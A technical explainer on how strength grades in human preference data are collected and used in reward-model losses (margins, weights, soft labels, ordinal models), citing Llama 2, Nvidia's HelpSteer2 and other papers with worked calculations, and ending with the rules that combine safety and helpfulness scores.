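Llama 2's annotators chose from four grades: "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better/unsure". The lowest grade combines a small difference with low certainty, so an annotator who couldn't tell which medical answer was right would use the same label as one who saw two nearly identical poems. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the lowest grade became "marginally better", which describes only the size of the difference.

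In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) used a signed scale for Nvidia's public dataset. Labels of −3, −2 and −1 mean that the first response is much better, better and slightly better, while 1, 2 and 3 mean that the second is slightly better, better and much better. The scale has no zero because they wanted annotators to look closely at small differences instead of choosing a neutral label. Annotators could also mark both responses as too poor to compare. Three to five people labelled most pairs independently.

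Nvidia's team turned these labels into one grade by averaging the three closest annotations and rounding the result. They dropped pairs whose three closest annotations were more than two points apart, and then pairs that averaged zero. They measured agreement with weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

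| Labels included | Weighted kappa | What the step removes |
|---|---|---|
| All raw labels | 0.489 | – |
| Three closest per pair, without wide spreads | 0.843 | Outlying annotations and 10% of pairs |
| The same, without averages of zero | 0.878 | Another 22% of pairs |

The raw figure is the best measure of how well people agree on both the direction and the strength of a preference. The later figures are higher partly because the procedure selects the annotations that agree best. They don't predict how well a new annotator would agree with the final grade.

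The filter drops a pair if its three closest annotations are more than two points apart or if their average rounds to zero. This happens exactly when those annotations disagree about which response is better, since three annotations that favor the same response are at most two points apart and can't average zero. For example, labels of −1, 2 and 3 are too far apart, while the average of −1, −1 and 1 rounds to zero. A "slightly better" pair in the final data is therefore one whose direction these three annotators agreed on. This makes the grades a cleaner measure of the size of a preference, but it removes the contested pairs, including any on which people have firm and opposite views. Using only the three closest annotations can also hide disagreement in the pairs that remain. For example, labels of 2, 2, 3 and −3 become a 2 because the −3 is left out.

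Before comparing two responses, annotators rated each one separately for helpfulness. The difference between the two ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the preference grade, and 93.4% of the strongest preferences had a rating difference of 3 or 4 points. Annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal ratings, so the comparison also captured differences that the ratings missed. But the same people gave the ratings and the preference grades in one sitting, so the correlation partly reflects their wish to be consistent.

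Slight preferences may also be more sensitive to irrelevant details. Annotators slightly preferred the second response in 18.5% of pairs and the first in 14.8%, and this difference accounts for most of their overall preference for the second response. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues suggest that people may favour what they read last, or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses.

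Annotators also use scales differently. In a study of aesthetic judgements, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators rated single items on a five-point scale. One annotator's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of extreme scores ranged from 10% to 81%. Annotators agreed more when they compared items in pairs. Grades of preference strength could have the same problem as the single-item ratings, because one person's "much better" may mean the same as another's "slightly better".

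*ResponseRank* (2025) compares stated strengths only within the labels of one annotator. It also tests annotation time and agreement among annotators as signals of strength. Using time assumes that people decide faster when a preference is strong. Because time also depends on reading speed, the length of the text and any written justification, the method compares times only for the same annotator and similar lengths. Agreement is measured among four annotators and weighted by whether each had a slight or a clear preference, which mixes the size of the preference and the level of agreement in one number.

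Another option is to keep disagreement in the training data. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses the split among annotators as the label, so if three of four people chose A, the target is 0.75 instead of 1. The reward model predicts both an average score and a spread for each answer. Unlike Nvidia's filtering, this approach needs pairs that annotators disagree on.

### Why the grades drift

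Meta collected the comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 weekly batches, using newer versions of the chat model to write the answers as training progressed. Over the batches, the share of pairs graded "negligibly better/unsure" rose sharply and the share graded "significantly better" fell. Meta attributes this to the better models more often producing two good answers, which made it harder for annotators to prefer one.

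The batches also grew, from about 5,600 comparisons in the first to 249,000 in the last. The final four batches contain 55% of all comparisons and the first four only 6%, so most of the data comes from the period when near-ties were common.

A reward model's average accuracy depends on the mix of preference strengths in the test data. Llama 2's helpfulness model was 26 points more accurate on comparisons with the highest grade of preference strength than on those with the lowest. If a tenth of the test data moved from the highest grade to the lowest, average accuracy would fall by 2.6 points, even if the model's accuracy on each grade stayed the same. Results by grade are therefore more informative than a single average when developers compare batches.

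The meaning of a grade could also change. Annotators who now see mostly similar answers might call a difference "significant" that they would once have called "slight". Meta also recruited more annotators over time and asked them for harder prompts. A developer would need to have early pairs regraded to distinguish changes in the answers from changes in the annotators' standards. The issue persisted with Llama 3. Meta made prompts more complex as the model improved and trained each new reward model on all the preference data collected so far, which mixed grades from different stages.

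### Strength from a vote of reward models

Many preference datasets have no strength grades. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, estimated strength from the choices alone. The researchers, mostly at Fudan University, trained ten reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, using the same data in a different random order each time. For pair $i$, they calculated the reward gap $d_{i,m}$ under each model $m$, then the mean and standard deviation of the ten gaps:

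$$\hat\mu_i = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10} d_{i,m}, \qquad \hat s_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10}(d_{i,m}-\hat\mu_i)^2}$$

They treated a clearly negative mean as a sign of a wrong label, a mean near zero as a sign of an ambiguous pair, and a large positive mean as a sign of a clear preference. Their examples show the range:

| Request | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Mean gap | Standard deviation |
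|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to study for a test | A remark that this is tough | A paragraph of study advice | −5.86 | 0.75 |
| Help with a running routine | A question about the kind of running | A question about the kind of program | 0.003 | 0.22 |
| A singer's home address | A refusal | An address | 9.16 | 0.99 |

About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative mean, although all ten models had trained on those labels. The standard deviation was less useful for sorting. It was highest at both ends of the range of means, so a high value could mean either a probable error or a very strong preference.

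The team checked the estimates in two ways. First, they had GPT-4 label validation pairs and compared its labels with the originals. The labels matched on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest estimated strength, 54.4% of those near zero and 16.4% of the 500 lowest. Second, they split the training data into ten equal groups by estimated strength and trained a new reward model on each. On the validation set, the models trained on the two lowest groups did worse than chance, and those trained on the next two did about as well as chance. The other six groups produced useful models, but the group with the highest estimated strength didn't produce the best one, apparently because its pairs contain simple patterns that a model can fit without learning much else. Reversing the labels in the two lowest groups improved the models trained on them.

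These results are good evidence that many of the flagged labels were wrong, or at least inconsistent with the rest of the data, but the method can't distinguish between the two. An uncommon but sincere preference also gets a negative mean, because the models have learned the majority's pattern. The method can also overestimate a preference. The ten models differ only in the order of their training data, so if annotators consistently favoured long answers, all ten would learn to do so and the measured preference would be strong. GPT-4 might share that bias. And because the estimate is a reward gap learned from choices, an obvious but trivial difference can look large, as with the spelling mistake.

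### When the model being trained supplies the strength

Training ten reward models takes a lot of compute, and later methods estimate the strength of a preference from the model being trained. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (Qin, Feng and Yang, 2024) adjusts the margin according to the reward model's own confidence, as a cheaper alternative to human grades.

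Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, developed a similar method, the Act-Adaptive Margin, for reward models that judge role-playing chatbots. Their reward model keeps its ability to generate text, so it can also calculate how probable each answer is. The margin is

$$M = \log p_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y_r \mid x)$$

If the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers are −40 and −46, $M$ is 6. Fang and colleagues interpret a high value as confidence that the chosen answer is better, but probability is an imperfect measure of quality. The log-probabilities here add up over every word, so a rejected answer can increase $M$ just by being longer. Fang and colleagues also add a small amount of ordinary text training so that the model doesn't lose its ability to play roles.

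The method raised agreement with human choices. On a test of whether an answer fits a character's background, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model scored 56.5%. The margin raised this to 65.0%, and the text training raised it to 68.6%. On a test of how engaging the character was, the scores were 55.1%, 61.5% and 66.4%. The ordinary models were weak, scoring 50.8% and 52.0% on characters they hadn't seen in training. The tests measured only whether the model picked the answer people preferred, so they don't show that $M$ matches how strongly people preferred it.

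Training can become circular, because the model's current estimates determine how hard it trains on each pair. With a reward gap of 0, the push to widen the gap is 0.88 when the margin $M$ is 2 but only 0.12 when $M$ is -2. Pairs whose labels disagree with the model's estimates therefore have the least influence. That helps if the labels are wrong, but it also means the model learns least from the pairs that could correct its errors.

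A related experiment in *ChARM* shows how this can go wrong. Fang and colleagues used the reward model to choose extra training pairs from unlabelled data, based on its reward gap plus $M$, and repeated the process four times. When they started with 2,250 human-labelled pairs for each of the two tests, average accuracy rose from 58.8% to 62.1%. When they started with 4,800, it rose from 61.3% to 63.1% after two rounds, then fell back to 61.3%, even though the training sets had grown to more than 8,000 pairs. They suspect the model overfitted to noise in the data.

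A labeller's judgement of strength can limit this circularity without requiring a numerical scale. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, show a labeller two preference pairs, which may have different prompts, and ask which preference is stronger. The current model's reward gap for the weaker pair then becomes the margin for the stronger one. If the gap is 0.8 for the weaker pair and 1.5 for the stronger pair, the loss for the stronger pair is $-\log\sigma(1.5-0.8) = 0.40$.

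Training treats the weaker pair's gap as fixed, because otherwise the model could reduce the loss by reversing its preference on that pair. Chittepu and colleagues also cap the margin and calculate it from a slowly updated copy of the model to keep the margin from changing too quickly.

They tested the method with DPO on a language model with 3 billion parameters. In the first experiment, they worked out which preference was stronger from existing scores by language models, and compared the results with using those scores directly as margins:

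| Source of the margin | Accuracy on test pairs | Rank correlation with score differences | Win rate against plain DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain DPO) | 71.2% | 0.300 | – |
| Scores | 71.9% | 0.345 | 61.3% |
| Comparisons, each pair equally often as the stronger one | 80.0% | 0.366 | 57.8% |
| Comparisons, drawn at random | 71.1% | 0.369 | 62.4% |

Random comparisons did about as well as the scores they came from, which suggests that the order of preference strengths contains most of the useful information. Giving every pair equal attention produced much higher accuracy than random comparisons, but worse answers. It raised accuracy on weak preferences but lowered it on strong ones, and Chittepu and colleagues think the model may have overfitted to noise in the weak preferences.

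In a second experiment, GPT-4.1-mini compared the strength of preferences, using a sample of 5,000 pairs. The win rate was 62.2%, compared with 56.9% when the original scores were used as margins. Accuracy was almost the same as with plain DPO. A reward model trained on the same source of preference data judged the wins, and it agreed with GPT-4.1-mini only 69% of the time. Chittepu and colleagues argue that people would find such comparisons easier to make reliably than numerical ratings, but language models supplied the strength judgements in both experiments.

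## Adding a margin or multiplying a weight in the reward-model loss

Once each preference pair has a grade of preference strength, the developer needs a place for it in the loss. For Llama 2, Meta put it inside the sigmoid, as a margin subtracted from the reward gap. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at Nvidia also tried it outside, multiplying the whole loss by a weight, and named the result Scaled Bradley-Terry. With $d$ for the reward gap, $m$ for the margin and $w$ for the loss weight, the three losses are

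$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{plain}} = -\log\sigma(d), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(d-m), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{weighted}} = -w\log\sigma(d)$$

Suppose annotators rated the chosen answer much better, but the reward model scores it only 1 point higher than the rejected one. The plain loss is 0.313. Subtracting a margin of 3 changes the gap inside the sigmoid from 1 to −2 and raises the loss to 2.127. Multiplying the plain loss by a weight of 3 instead raises it to 0.940.

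Touvron and colleagues added the margin so that the reward model would learn to score answers further apart when they differ more. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) gives a second reason, which is that a reward model can overfit if it learns only which answer is better and not by how much, especially when the data are noisy.

### How hard each loss pushes

The plain loss pushes the gap $d$ upwards with strength $1-\sigma(d) = \sigma(-d)$. The margin loss replaces $d$ with $d-m$, so its push is $\sigma(m-d)$. Multiplying the plain loss by $w$ makes the push $w\,\sigma(-d)$.

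| Reward gap | Plain loss, or weight 1 | Margin 1 | Margin 3 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.142 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.807 |
| −3 | 0.953 | 0.982 | 0.998 | 2.858 |

Adding a margin means the gap between the two responses' scores must be larger before the gradient fades, but the size of the gradient with respect to that gap never exceeds 1. Under the plain loss, it has fallen to 0.047 at a gap of 3. With a margin of 3, it doesn't fall that far until the gap reaches 6. A weight multiplies the gradient at every gap, but delays the fading much less. With a weight of 3, the gradient falls to 0.047 at a gap of about 4.1.

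A margin of 3 and a weight of 3 have nearly the same effect when the reward model scores the preferred response 1 point above the rejected one. When this gap is 3, the gradient with the margin is about 3.5 times as large as with the weight, so the margin keeps training the model on pairs it already orders correctly. When the gap is −3, the gradient with the weight is almost three times as large as with the margin, so the weight concentrates training on strong preferences that the model gets wrong.

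The weight that would have the same effect as a given margin depends on the gap. When the gap is much wider than the margin, $\sigma(m-d)$ is close to $e^m\sigma(-d)$, so a margin of 3 acts like a weight of about 20. On pairs that the model gets badly wrong, the same margin acts like a weight of about 1.

A weight of 3 has the same effect on the average loss as including the pair three times in the data. Nvidia trained with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients, so tripling every weight would change little. The ratios between weights matter more, because when the model can't fit every pair, training favours those with higher weights.

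### Where the gap settles

Annotators often disagree, so a reward model trained on many similar pairs learns a score gap that balances the conflicting labels. The three losses produce different gaps. The figures below are calculated from the formulas and are not experimental results.

Suppose 90% of annotators prefer answer A, 10% prefer answer B, and all of them give the same grade, so that $m$ is the same for both directions. With $d$ as the score of A minus the score of B, the labels for A push the gap up and the labels for B push it down. The gap settles where the two balance:

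$$0.9\,\sigma(m-d) = 0.1\,\sigma(m+d)$$

Writing $x = e^d$ turns this into a quadratic equation, $x^2 - 8e^m x - 9 = 0$, whose positive solution is

$$e^d = 4e^m + \sqrt{16e^{2m}+9}$$

With no margin this gives $e^d = 9$, the actual odds of 9 to 1, and a gap of $\ln 9 = 2.20$. The weighted loss has the same solution, because $w$ appears on both sides of the balance and cancels. A margin of 1 moves the gap to about 3.10, and a margin of 3 moves it to about 5.08. The same calculation for other splits gives:

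| Share of annotators preferring A | Plain or weighted loss | Margin 1 | Margin 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.73 | 2.32 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.78 | 3.70 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.10 | 5.08 |

Under the plain loss, a developer can read the gap as log-odds, so a gap of 2.20 means that about 90% of people would choose A. This no longer works with a margin, because the usual formula would turn a gap of 5.08 into a 99.4% preference for A when the true figure is 90%. If people split 60/40 on a pair but all grade their preference as strong, that pair ends up with a wider gap than a 90/10 pair trained without a margin.

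The scores are hard to convert back because the distortion depends on the grade. New answers scored during policy training have no grade, so the developer doesn't know how much of the gap between their scores to attribute to the margin.

With the weighted loss, the reward gap matches the log-odds of people's preferences only if the grades are the same in both directions. If the 90% who prefer A call it much better, with a weight of 3, and the 10% who prefer B call it slightly better, with a weight of 1, the effective odds become 27 to 1. The gap then settles at 3.30, which corresponds to a 96% probability of preferring A. The developer may want this, since the majority feels more strongly, but the gap no longer predicts how many people would choose A.

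If all annotators agree, no finite gap minimizes any of the three losses, so the gap keeps growing, more and more slowly, until training stops. Its final size depends on the learning rate, the amount of training and what the model learns from other pairs. A margin or a weight makes the gap grow faster.

### Meta's test of the margin

Touvron and colleagues compared two margin schedules with the plain loss, using Llama 2's helpfulness reward model. The small schedule had margins of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, from the strongest grade to the weakest, and the large one had 3, 2, 1 and 0. The table shows how often each model gave the chosen answer the higher score on Meta's helpfulness test:

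| Margin schedule | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Large | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The margin improved accuracy most on the clearest pairs, by 1.3 points with the small margins and 1.6 with the large ones. Touvron and colleagues consider accuracy on these pairs the most important for improving the chat model, so they could reasonably see the gain as worthwhile. On average, though, the margin added only about half a point, and tripling its size added nothing further.

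On near-ties, the large margins did 0.7 points worse than the small ones and 0.2 points worse than no margin. Both schedules give near-ties a margin of 0, so the loss function for those pairs is the same as with no margin. The decline must come from the other pairs, whose larger gradients change the parameters that all pairs share. When the score gap is 0, the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has magnitude 0.95 for a pair with a margin of 3 and 0.50 for a near-tie. A large margin thus partly works as a weight early in training, reducing the influence of the weakest preferences.

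The test set is too small for firm conclusions about the differences in average accuracy. Meta held out 1,000 pairs from each of its 14 batches, so the helpfulness test has at most about 14,000 pairs. The standard error of a single accuracy figure near 62.5% would then be about 0.4 points. Testing all three models on the same pairs reduces this uncertainty, but retraining each model with the data in a different random order could also shift the results by a few tenths of a point. The steady improvement on the two strongest grades is more convincing than the difference between 62.5% and 63.0%.

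Meta didn't run the same comparison for the safety model. It also didn't try the same margin for every pair, which would have shown whether the improvement came from the grades or from requiring wider gaps in general.

Touvron and colleagues plotted the scores for the test set and found that the margin also pushed them towards the extremes, forming two separate groups. The larger margin split them more strongly. The calculation above suggests why. Suppose the two scores of the 90/10 pair are equally far above and below zero, and a sigmoid converts them to a scale from 0 to 1. Without a margin they are 0.75 and 0.25. With a margin of 3 they are 0.93 and 0.07, which are closer to the extremes.

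Touvron and colleagues suggested future work on reward calibration, because reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO can be sensitive to changes in the reward distribution. Stretching the scores without changing their order doesn't affect rejection sampling, but it does affect any rule that adds a helpfulness score to a safety score.

Touvron and colleagues separately had three annotators rate single answers on a seven-point scale. They described Meta's reward models as well calibrated overall because the models' average scores agreed with the human ratings. This is useful evidence that the scores are meaningful outside a comparison, but it is a looser sense of calibration than matching log-odds. Average scores can rise with quality even if a gap of 1 no longer means that 73% of people prefer the higher-scoring answer.

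Meta removed the margin from the reward-model loss for Llama 3.

### Nvidia's comparison of margins and weights

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared the plain, margin and weighted losses on the same data. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 6,766 preference pairs, using each pair's grade of 1, 2 or 3 as the margin in one loss and the weight in another. The margins matched Meta's large schedule, except that no pair had a margin of 0.

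They ran the comparison twice, first starting each reward model with a new output layer, then starting each from a regression model already trained to predict annotators' helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. They tested the models on RewardBench, which has 2,985 tasks in four categories, and the overall score is the average of the four category scores. One category, Chat-Hard, pairs good answers with better ones.

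| Starting point | Loss | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | Plain | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| From scratch | Margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| From scratch | Weighted | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Regression model | Plain | 92.7 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
| Regression model | Margin | 93.0 | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
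| Regression model | Weighted | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

The weighted loss did best both times, beating the margin loss by 1.2 points when training started from scratch and by 0.7 points when it started from the regression model. The regression model scored 93.0 before this second round of training, and only the weighted loss improved on that score.

These leads are small compared with the effects of other factors on the score. Nvidia's team later removed 42 prompts that partly overlapped with RewardBench's, fewer than 1% of the total, and retrained the best weighted model. Its score fell from 93.7 to 93.3. If the removed prompts had little influence, as the team believes, the 0.4-point drop gives an idea of how much the score varies between training runs. Putting back the pairs on which annotators' grades varied widely lowered the score to 92.7, so filtering the data mattered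 about as much as the choice of loss.

The team's model selection adds further uncertainty. They tried three learning rates for each loss, scored up to four saved versions from each run on RewardBench, and reported the highest score. This treats the three losses equally, but part of a small lead could come from luck in the selection. Training consisted of only about 53 updates, and the team didn't report repeated runs with different random seeds.

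The category scores also vary in ways that the overall score doesn't show. When training started from scratch, the margin loss scored 4.1 points higher than the plain loss on safety and 3.1 points lower on reasoning. The safety gain is not enough to conclude that margins make a reward model better at judging safety, because Nvidia's prompts and answers contained no unsafe content, so the models had no direct training on such judgements. The gain was also only 0.3 points when training started from the regression model.

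Nvidia's comparison also used only one set of margins. In Meta's experiment, large margins did no better on average than small ones, so Nvidia's results don't show whether a weighted loss would beat a margin loss with smaller margins. The results support weighting as a reasonable choice for data like Nvidia's, but don't establish that it is better in general.

### Nvidia's reasons for preferring a weight

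Wang, Bukharin and colleagues give several reasons why the weighted loss might work better. The first is that it doesn't require the gap between the two scores to reach a chosen number. The margins of 1, 2 and 3 are arbitrary, because annotators who say "much better" aren't saying that the scores should differ by 3.

Another reason concerns pairs that the model already orders correctly. With a gap of 1 and a grade of 3, the margin loss is 2.13, and the team argues that such a high loss could push the model away from a correct prediction. This can't happen for that pair alone, because the margin loss always pushes the gap wider. The model can only become wrong about other pairs, when the changes that widen this gap also affect them. Llama 2's results on near-ties suggest that this happens, though only slightly.

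They also point out that the weighted loss penalises serious mistakes more. If the reward model scores the preferred response 3 points below the rejected one and the preference has a grade of 3, the weighted loss is 9.15 and the margin loss is 6.00. The gradient with respect to the score gap matters more than the size of the loss, and it differs proportionally more, with a magnitude of 2.86 for the weighted loss and 1.00 for the margin loss. The larger gradient helps if the label is right.

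Finally, they argue that the weighted loss is more robust to wrong labels, because annotators make more mistakes on slight preferences, which get the least weight. That is plausible for their data, since they had dropped pairs whose closest annotations disagreed about which answer was better. Without that filter, a strong preference recorded backwards would do more damage under the weighted loss. If the model correctly scored the other answer higher, with a gap of −3, the loss would push it in the wrong direction with a strength of 2.86 instead of about 1. A developer who can't check strong labels might therefore prefer a margin, or use smaller weights.

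### Margins without strength grades

Qin, Feng and Yang had GPT-4 sort part of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data into four grades of preference strength, like Meta's. They then trained reward models with and without margins based on these grades. The margins raised accuracy from 60.8% to 61.7% on Anthropic's test set and from 64.3% to 65.6% on the pairs that GPT-4 had graded. These gains are about the same size as Llama 2's.

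Their own method uses no grades. It sets the margin to the average reward gap in each training batch and applies it to every pair whose gap is below that average. The other pairs keep the plain loss. If a batch contains gaps of −1, 0.5, 1 and 3.5, the average is 1, so the first two pairs get a margin of 1. This raises the push on the first pair from 0.73 to 0.88 and on the second from 0.38 to 0.62. The margin grows as the average gap widens.

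This method raised accuracy in all 30 comparisons, which covered five language models (410 million to 7 billion parameters) on six preference datasets. The median gain was about 0.7 percentage points. The largest gain by far was for the smallest model on Anthropic's data, from 58.9% to 65.2%. The largest model gained 0.3 percentage points on the same data.

This method gives wider target gaps to pairs that are hard for the model, whether or not people strongly prefer the chosen answer. Yet its typical gain is similar to those from human grades in Llama 2 and from GPT-4's grades. Some of the benefit of a graded margin may therefore come from continuing to widen narrow gaps, which doesn't require knowing how strong the preferences are. A direct test would compare the real grades with the same grades randomly reassigned to other pairs. If the shuffled grades worked just as well, annotators would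 not need to grade pairs for the margin.

### Loss weights called margins

Some papers call a loss weight a "margin", which makes their results easy to misread. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes the "margin" used for INF-ORM, a 2024 reward model. GPT-4o judged how much better the chosen answer was, and the "margin" was 10 for much better, 3 for better and 1 for slightly better. The paper's version of the formula multiplies the loss by this number, so it is a weight in the terms used here.

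The difference matters when a developer copies the numbers. As a weight, 10 makes one clear preference count as much as ten slight ones. As a margin inside the sigmoid, it would require a gap of 10, which under the plain loss would mean odds of about 22,000 to 1. For a pair with a gap of 3, the push would be 0.999 with the margin and 0.47 with the weight.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* applied these weights to role-playing conversations. Each answer had a quality label of good, normal or bad. A pair got a weight of 1 if both answers had the same label, 3 if the labels were one step apart, and 10 if one answer was good and the other bad. The tests used a model with 7 billion parameters and 500 questions, with five to ten answers each:

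| Training data | Loss | Pairs ordered correctly | Top-scoring answer is good | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role play only | Plain | 70.4 | 48.6 | 63.5 |
| Role play only | Weighted | 71.0 | 49.3 | 64.2 |
| Role play and general | Plain | 73.8 | 51.2 | 66.3 |
| Role play and general | Weighted | 75.3 | 53.4 | 67.9 |

The weighted loss was better on every measure, by 0.7 points overall with role-play data and by 1.6 with the mixed data. But the test has only 500 questions, so the gain from 51.2% to 53.4% is 11 questions, and the standard error of each figure is about 2 points. The direction agrees with Nvidia's result, but the paper didn't compare the weighted loss with a true margin.

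Besides its average over four benchmarks, the paper reports one that leaves out RewardBench, the benchmark Nvidia used, because of known contamination, meaning that test material may have entered training data. Nvidia's 2024 figures are therefore better evidence of how its three losses compare, since all three used the same preference data, than of how accurate any of the models would be on new tasks.

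### Soft labels

A third approach turns the grade into a probability. Instead of treating the recorded choice as certain, the developer trains the reward model to predict it with probability $p$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = -p\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-d)$$

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which credits this method to Gunter and colleagues, gives example probabilities of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for four grades. The loss is lowest when $\sigma(d)=p$, so these probabilities correspond to gaps of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. The push, $p-\sigma(d)$, becomes negative when a pair's gap is wider than the one for its grade. For a slight preference with $p=0.65$ and a gap of 3, the push is −0.30, so training narrows the gap. Neither a margin nor a weight can narrow the gap for a correctly ordered pair.

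The gap can be read as log-odds only if the chosen probabilities are right. A developer could check them by collecting several labels per pair and measuring how often other people make the same choice for each grade. Applying these probabilities to conflicting labels can count disagreement twice. If 90% of annotators choose A and the developer sets $p=0.95$ for every label, the average target for A is $0.9\times0.95+0.1\times0.05=0.86$, and the gap settles at 1.82 instead of 2.20. Soft labels also can't represent a small difference that everyone notices, such as a spelling mistake, because a low $p$ means that people disagree.

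### Whether the losses match how people grade

*Beyond Binary Preferences* objects to all three methods because they lack a mathematical account of how people assign grades. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of each choice from the scores, but a margin of 3 or a weight of 3 does not give the probability that an annotator will say "significantly better". The developer also has to choose these numbers by hand.

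This is slightly too strict for the margin, because a standard statistical model explains part of it. In an ordered logit model, an annotator perceives the reward gap $d$ plus random logistic noise, and picks a grade according to which thresholds the result exceeds. Suppose the thresholds are 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "significantly better". The probability of the top grade is then $\sigma(d-3)$, and its negative logarithm is exactly the loss with a margin of 3.

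The match fails for the lower grades. An annotator says "slightly better" when the perceived difference lies between 1 and 2, which has probability

$$P(\text{slightly better}) = \sigma(d-1)-\sigma(d-2)$$

This probability is highest at a gap of 1.5. At a gap of 5 it falls to 0.029, which gives a loss of 3.53, compared with 0.018 for the loss with a margin of 1. The margin in effect treats "slightly better" as "at least slightly better", so it sets a lower limit on the gap but no upper one. This helps explain why margins stretch the scores. The ordered model would discourage overly wide gaps for slight preferences, and a developer could learn its thresholds from data instead of choosing them.

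*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* changes the reward model's output instead. For each answer, the model assigns a probability to each whole-number score from 1 to 9, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the chosen answer scores higher than the rejected one. Suppose the chosen answer is equally likely to score 7 or 8, and the rejected one has a 40% chance of scoring 6 and a 60% chance of scoring 7. The chosen answer scores higher with probability $0.5\times0.4+0.5\times1=0.7$, since a tie at 7 doesn't count.

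The basic form of this method uses no information about preference strength, yet it did about as well as the weighted loss on the role-play test. It scored 64.3 overall with role-play data and 68.1 with the mixed data. A second version uses the quality labels to train the model to score bad answers from 1 to 3, normal ones from 4 to 6 and good ones from 7 to 9. It scored 65.4 with role-play data and 70.2 with the mixed data, 1.2 and 2.3 points more than the weighted loss with the same kind of labels.

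The labels also improved calibration. On RewardBench, the average difference between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 10.6 percentage points for the basic 32-billion-parameter version and 5.2 for the version with quality labels. But these labels describe single answers, and two good answers can still differ in quality. For general data, labels from an AI model with simple manual corrections raised scores on some benchmarks and lowered them on others. According to the paper, errors in the labels may be the cause, since carefully made human labels gave consistent gains on role play.

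## Rules that turn two scores into one reward

A combination rule turns an answer's safety and helpfulness scores into the single reward that policy training needs. The rule determines how much extra helpfulness can make up for a loss of safety, and so which answers the policy learns to give.

### Sum, product, minimum and gate

Let $s$ be an answer's safety score and $h$ its helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. The simplest rules are these:

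| Rule | Reward | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | $ws + (1-w)h$ | A point of safety is always worth the same amount of helpfulness |
| Product | $s \times h$ | Doubling one score makes up for halving the other |
| Minimum | $\min(s, h)$ | Nothing makes up for the lower score |
| Gate | $s$ if a condition holds, otherwise $h$ | Only one score matters for any given answer |

A detailed but dangerous answer might have $s = 0.2$ and $h = 1.0$, while a more careful one scores 0.6 on both. With equal weights, the sum gives each a reward of 0.6. The product gives the dangerous answer 0.2 and the careful one 0.36, and the minimum gives them 0.2 and 0.6.

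*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) makes two objections to adding scores together. Good scores on some qualities can hide a very low score on another. A sum also rewards improving a satisfactory score as much as improving an unacceptable one. Putting more weight on safety reduces the first problem but worsens the second, because it increases the reward for making safe answers even safer, which a model can easily do by refusing.

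A weighted sum can also fail to favour a compromise, whatever the weights. Suppose a flat refusal scores 1 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, a full answer scores 0 and 1, and a partial answer scores 0.45 on both. If the weights sum to 1, the partial answer's reward is always 0.45, while either the refusal or the full answer gets at least 0.5. The product and the minimum both favour the partial answer.

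Multiplying the two scores works only if neither can be negative, since −2 times −3 is 6. If the reward is the minimum of the two, improving the higher score doesn't increase it, and a safety score of 0.6 counts as exactly as bad as a helpfulness score of 0.6, although the two come from different models. Multiplying one score by a positive constant can also change which answer has the highest minimum, but not which has the highest product.

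A gate uses the safety score as the reward when a condition is met and the helpfulness score otherwise. Extra helpfulness therefore does not raise the reward when the condition is met, and small differences in safety are ignored when it is not. This suits a developer who thinks most prompts raise no safety question, but it depends heavily on choosing the right condition. A related approach maximizes helpfulness while limiting harmfulness.

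### Llama 2's gate

For PPO, Touvron and colleagues combined the scores with a gate:

$$R_c = \begin{cases} s & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky or } s < 0.15 \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$\tilde R_c = \text{whiten}\left(\ln \frac{R_c}{1-R_c}\right)$$

Meta tagged the prompts in its dataset that might elicit unsafe answers. The reward is the safety score if the prompt is tagged or if the safety score is below 0.15. Otherwise, the reward is the helpfulness score.

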